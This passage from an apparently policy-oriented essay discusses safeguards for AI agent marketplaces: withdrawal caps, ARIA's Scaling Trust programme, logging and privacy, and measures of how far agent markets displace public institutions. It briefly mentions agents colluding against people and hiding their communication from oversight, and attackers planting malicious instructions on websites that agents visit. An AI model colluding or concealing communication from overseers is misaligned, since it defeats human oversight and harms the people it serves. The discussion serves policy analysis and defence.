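These delays give principals a reason to leave, as premise 2 implies. A seller would rather have final payment in three seconds than in 30 days, and might offer a lower price to buyers who accept that. But protection also attracts customers. Shops accept cards despite chargebacks, partly because their customers want to pay that way. The designs most likely to survive competition delay large or disputed purchases but not small, routine ones.

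### A cap on money leaving an agent market

Policymakers could also limit permeability, meaning how far events in an agent economy affect the human one. Chan and colleagues propose separating agents' traffic from other traffic on a service such as a booking website. If a harmful program spread among agents, the website could close the agents' entrance and stay open to people.

A limit could apply to money instead. Suppose a marketplace lets each account withdraw no more than $10,000 a day to a bank. A thief who tricks other agents out of $500,000 would need 50 days to take it all out, which gives the operator time to notice and freeze the rest. With *V* dollars to withdraw, *n* accounts and a limit of *L* dollars per account, the number of days is:

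*days* = *V* / (*n* × *L*)

If the thief splits the money among 50 accounts, the thief can move it all out in one day. New accounts cost almost nothing unless somebody checks who owns them, so the cap has to apply to each responsible party rather than each account. This requires identity binding, and a thief who recruits 50 real people to open accounts could still defeat the cap.

A cap on the whole market's withdrawals, say $1 million a day, would stop a thief from taking more by splitting the theft across many accounts. But honest traders would have to queue behind one another, and a rumour of trouble could make them all try to withdraw at once. An attacker might also use up the day's allowance to trap everyone else's money.

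Either cap would hurt large, honest suppliers. Under the $10,000 limit, a supplier that earned $40,000 a day could not withdraw its income as fast as it arrived, so the operator would probably have to exempt suppliers it had vetted. Members could also avoid the cap by selling the keys to a full wallet for cash outside the market. Because the cap covers only money, it would not stop bad data or inflated prices from reaching the human economy through ordinary purchases.

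### The case for building the channels well

Restrictions like these treat agent markets mainly as a source of danger, but the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is more hopeful. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) sets out a programme to help agents make contracts with one another securely and "without intermediaries". These contracts include technical arrangements for sharing data as well as legal agreements. The programme has nearly £50 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme page.

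In one of the programme's examples, a borrower shows a lender her financial history and receives proof that the lender deleted it after the decision. In another, a delivery vehicle's agent pays residents' agents a small pollution fee to use their street. Today, two pence of pollution is too small to justify a contract, so a council either bans vehicles or lets them all in. Agents would add dealings that no market or court now handles rather than replace existing ones, although the council might have less reason to set rules for the street.

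ARIA also argues that if agents can't deal directly, they will have to go through shared platforms that control identity, rules and fees and can see everything. This is a serious argument against simply restricting direct channels, because the restrictions could strengthen those platforms. But intermediaries are also the companies that authorities can most easily order to stop a payment. A system without them would need another way to enforce court decisions.

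The programme covers some of what this would require. ARIA wants agents to report back to their users in a form users can inspect and verify, and the programme includes contracting languages that provide for logs and dispute resolution. But ARIA expects to focus more on how agents negotiate and design security than on the reports. The first version of its thesis, *Scaling Trust* (November 2025), described identity for agents as necessary for recourse and traceability but listed it among the things ARIA didn't expect to fund. The second version dropped the list. ARIA tells applicants in *Scaling Trust FAQs Webinar 1* that "this is not an AI safety programme" and that proposals too focused on safety will be at a disadvantage.

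ARIA acknowledges that agents skilled in cryptography might collude against people, and asks how such agents will interact with existing institutions. It lists hiding the true nature of their communication from oversight among the new abilities agents could use. Cryptographic tools that could protect a patient's records could also be used to conceal a cartel.

The programme plans to test agents in an Arena, a physical site in the UK where they will run organisations in a small economy, make payments and sell real products. Other teams will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. ARIA first planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to do so in early 2027, according to its *Scaling Trust* funding page. Under the published plan, agents score points for completing tasks and for obeying their users' security policies. Neither score measures whether an outsider could understand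 or contest a deal. The organisers could add such a test, for example by asking an auditor to explain a sample of deals from the records alone.

### What should stay private

Companies have good reasons to keep some dealings secret, as the airline's search for rooms shows. Chan and colleagues also warn that less anonymity could endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowers. Logs also attract thieves, and someone who stole a list of the websites an agent often visits could plant malicious instructions on those sites.

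New cryptographic techniques might ease the conflict by letting a marketplace prove that it calculated a refund by its published formula without revealing who received it. ARIA considers these techniques impractical for many uses so far, while secure hardware that can do similar work is already practical but offers weaker guarantees. With either method, people would still have to judge whether the formula was fair.

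Secrecy is easiest to justify for budgets and bids during bargaining, and it becomes harder to justify with time. A hotel that knows an airline is short of rooms tonight can charge it more, but that information will be of little use next year. Publishing prices after a delay would therefore do little harm to the bargainers, and it could also hinder collusion. The reasons for a decision on a complaint deserve less protection, because a marketplace can usually remove the names and still publish the rule it applied. An auditor with access to a random sample of full records could check that the published versions were accurate.

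### Measuring displacement as well as misconduct

Most of these designs would help catch cheating, but they would reveal much less about an institution that was losing influence while everyone followed the rules.

| Design | Misconduct it could expose | What it could show about displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Who sold the false records | Nothing by themselves |
| Logs held by an outsider | Altered messages | How many disputes marketplaces decide, if somebody counts them |
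| Shared records of commitments | An acceptance that doesn't match the offer | Little, because each party sees only its own deals |
| Appeals to a person | Wrong decisions that somebody contests | Whether reviewers follow the courts, if they publish reasons |
| Delays and caps | Unusually large or frequent transfers | How much money leaves the agent market, but not who sets its rules |

Chan and colleagues deliberately leave out widespread effects such as unemployment. They do suggest that separate data on agents' transactions could reveal agents' effects on the wider economy, which is the closest they come to measuring displacement. That would work only if most agents used the separate channels, but many may soon be able to use ordinary websites as easily as people do.

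A simple measure is the share of disputes that public venues decide, which falls from 100% to 5% in the tribunal example. To calculate it, a regulator would need marketplaces to report how many complaints they resolve, sorted by subject and size so that small claims nobody would have taken to court don't distort the result. For prices, the regulator could estimate the share of trade at prices set in a public market or copied from one. Copied prices have to count because, as with US shares, much private trading may still follow public prices.

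Neither share shows whether private decisions still respond to public ones. A researcher could put a number on this with the earlier test of changing the tribunal's awards. Refunds might have risen anyway, so the researcher would compare them with refunds in disputes that the change doesn't affect:

*response* = (change in affected refunds − change in unaffected refunds) / change in the tribunal's awards

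Suppose the tribunal doubles its awards for stale data, a rise of 100%. Over the next year, marketplace refunds for stale data rise by 30%, and refunds for missing files, which the ruling doesn't cover, rise by 5%. The response is (30 − 5)/100, or 0.25. A response near 1 would mean that the tribunal still largely determined the refunds, and a response near 0 would mean that the marketplaces ignored it. The estimate would be too low if marketplaces had already raised their refunds in anticipation of the ruling.

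Premise 5 needs a separate measure. Once a year, a regulator could ask a sample of importers to try to buy what they need for a week without agents. If fewer suppliers answered each year, it would be getting harder to bring the dealings back, even if the courts' statistics looked good.

All these measures need a baseline. Companies rarely record the small disputes they now settle by telephone. Unless someone counts these disputes before agents start handling them, later researchers won't be able to tell how many the courts had influenced.
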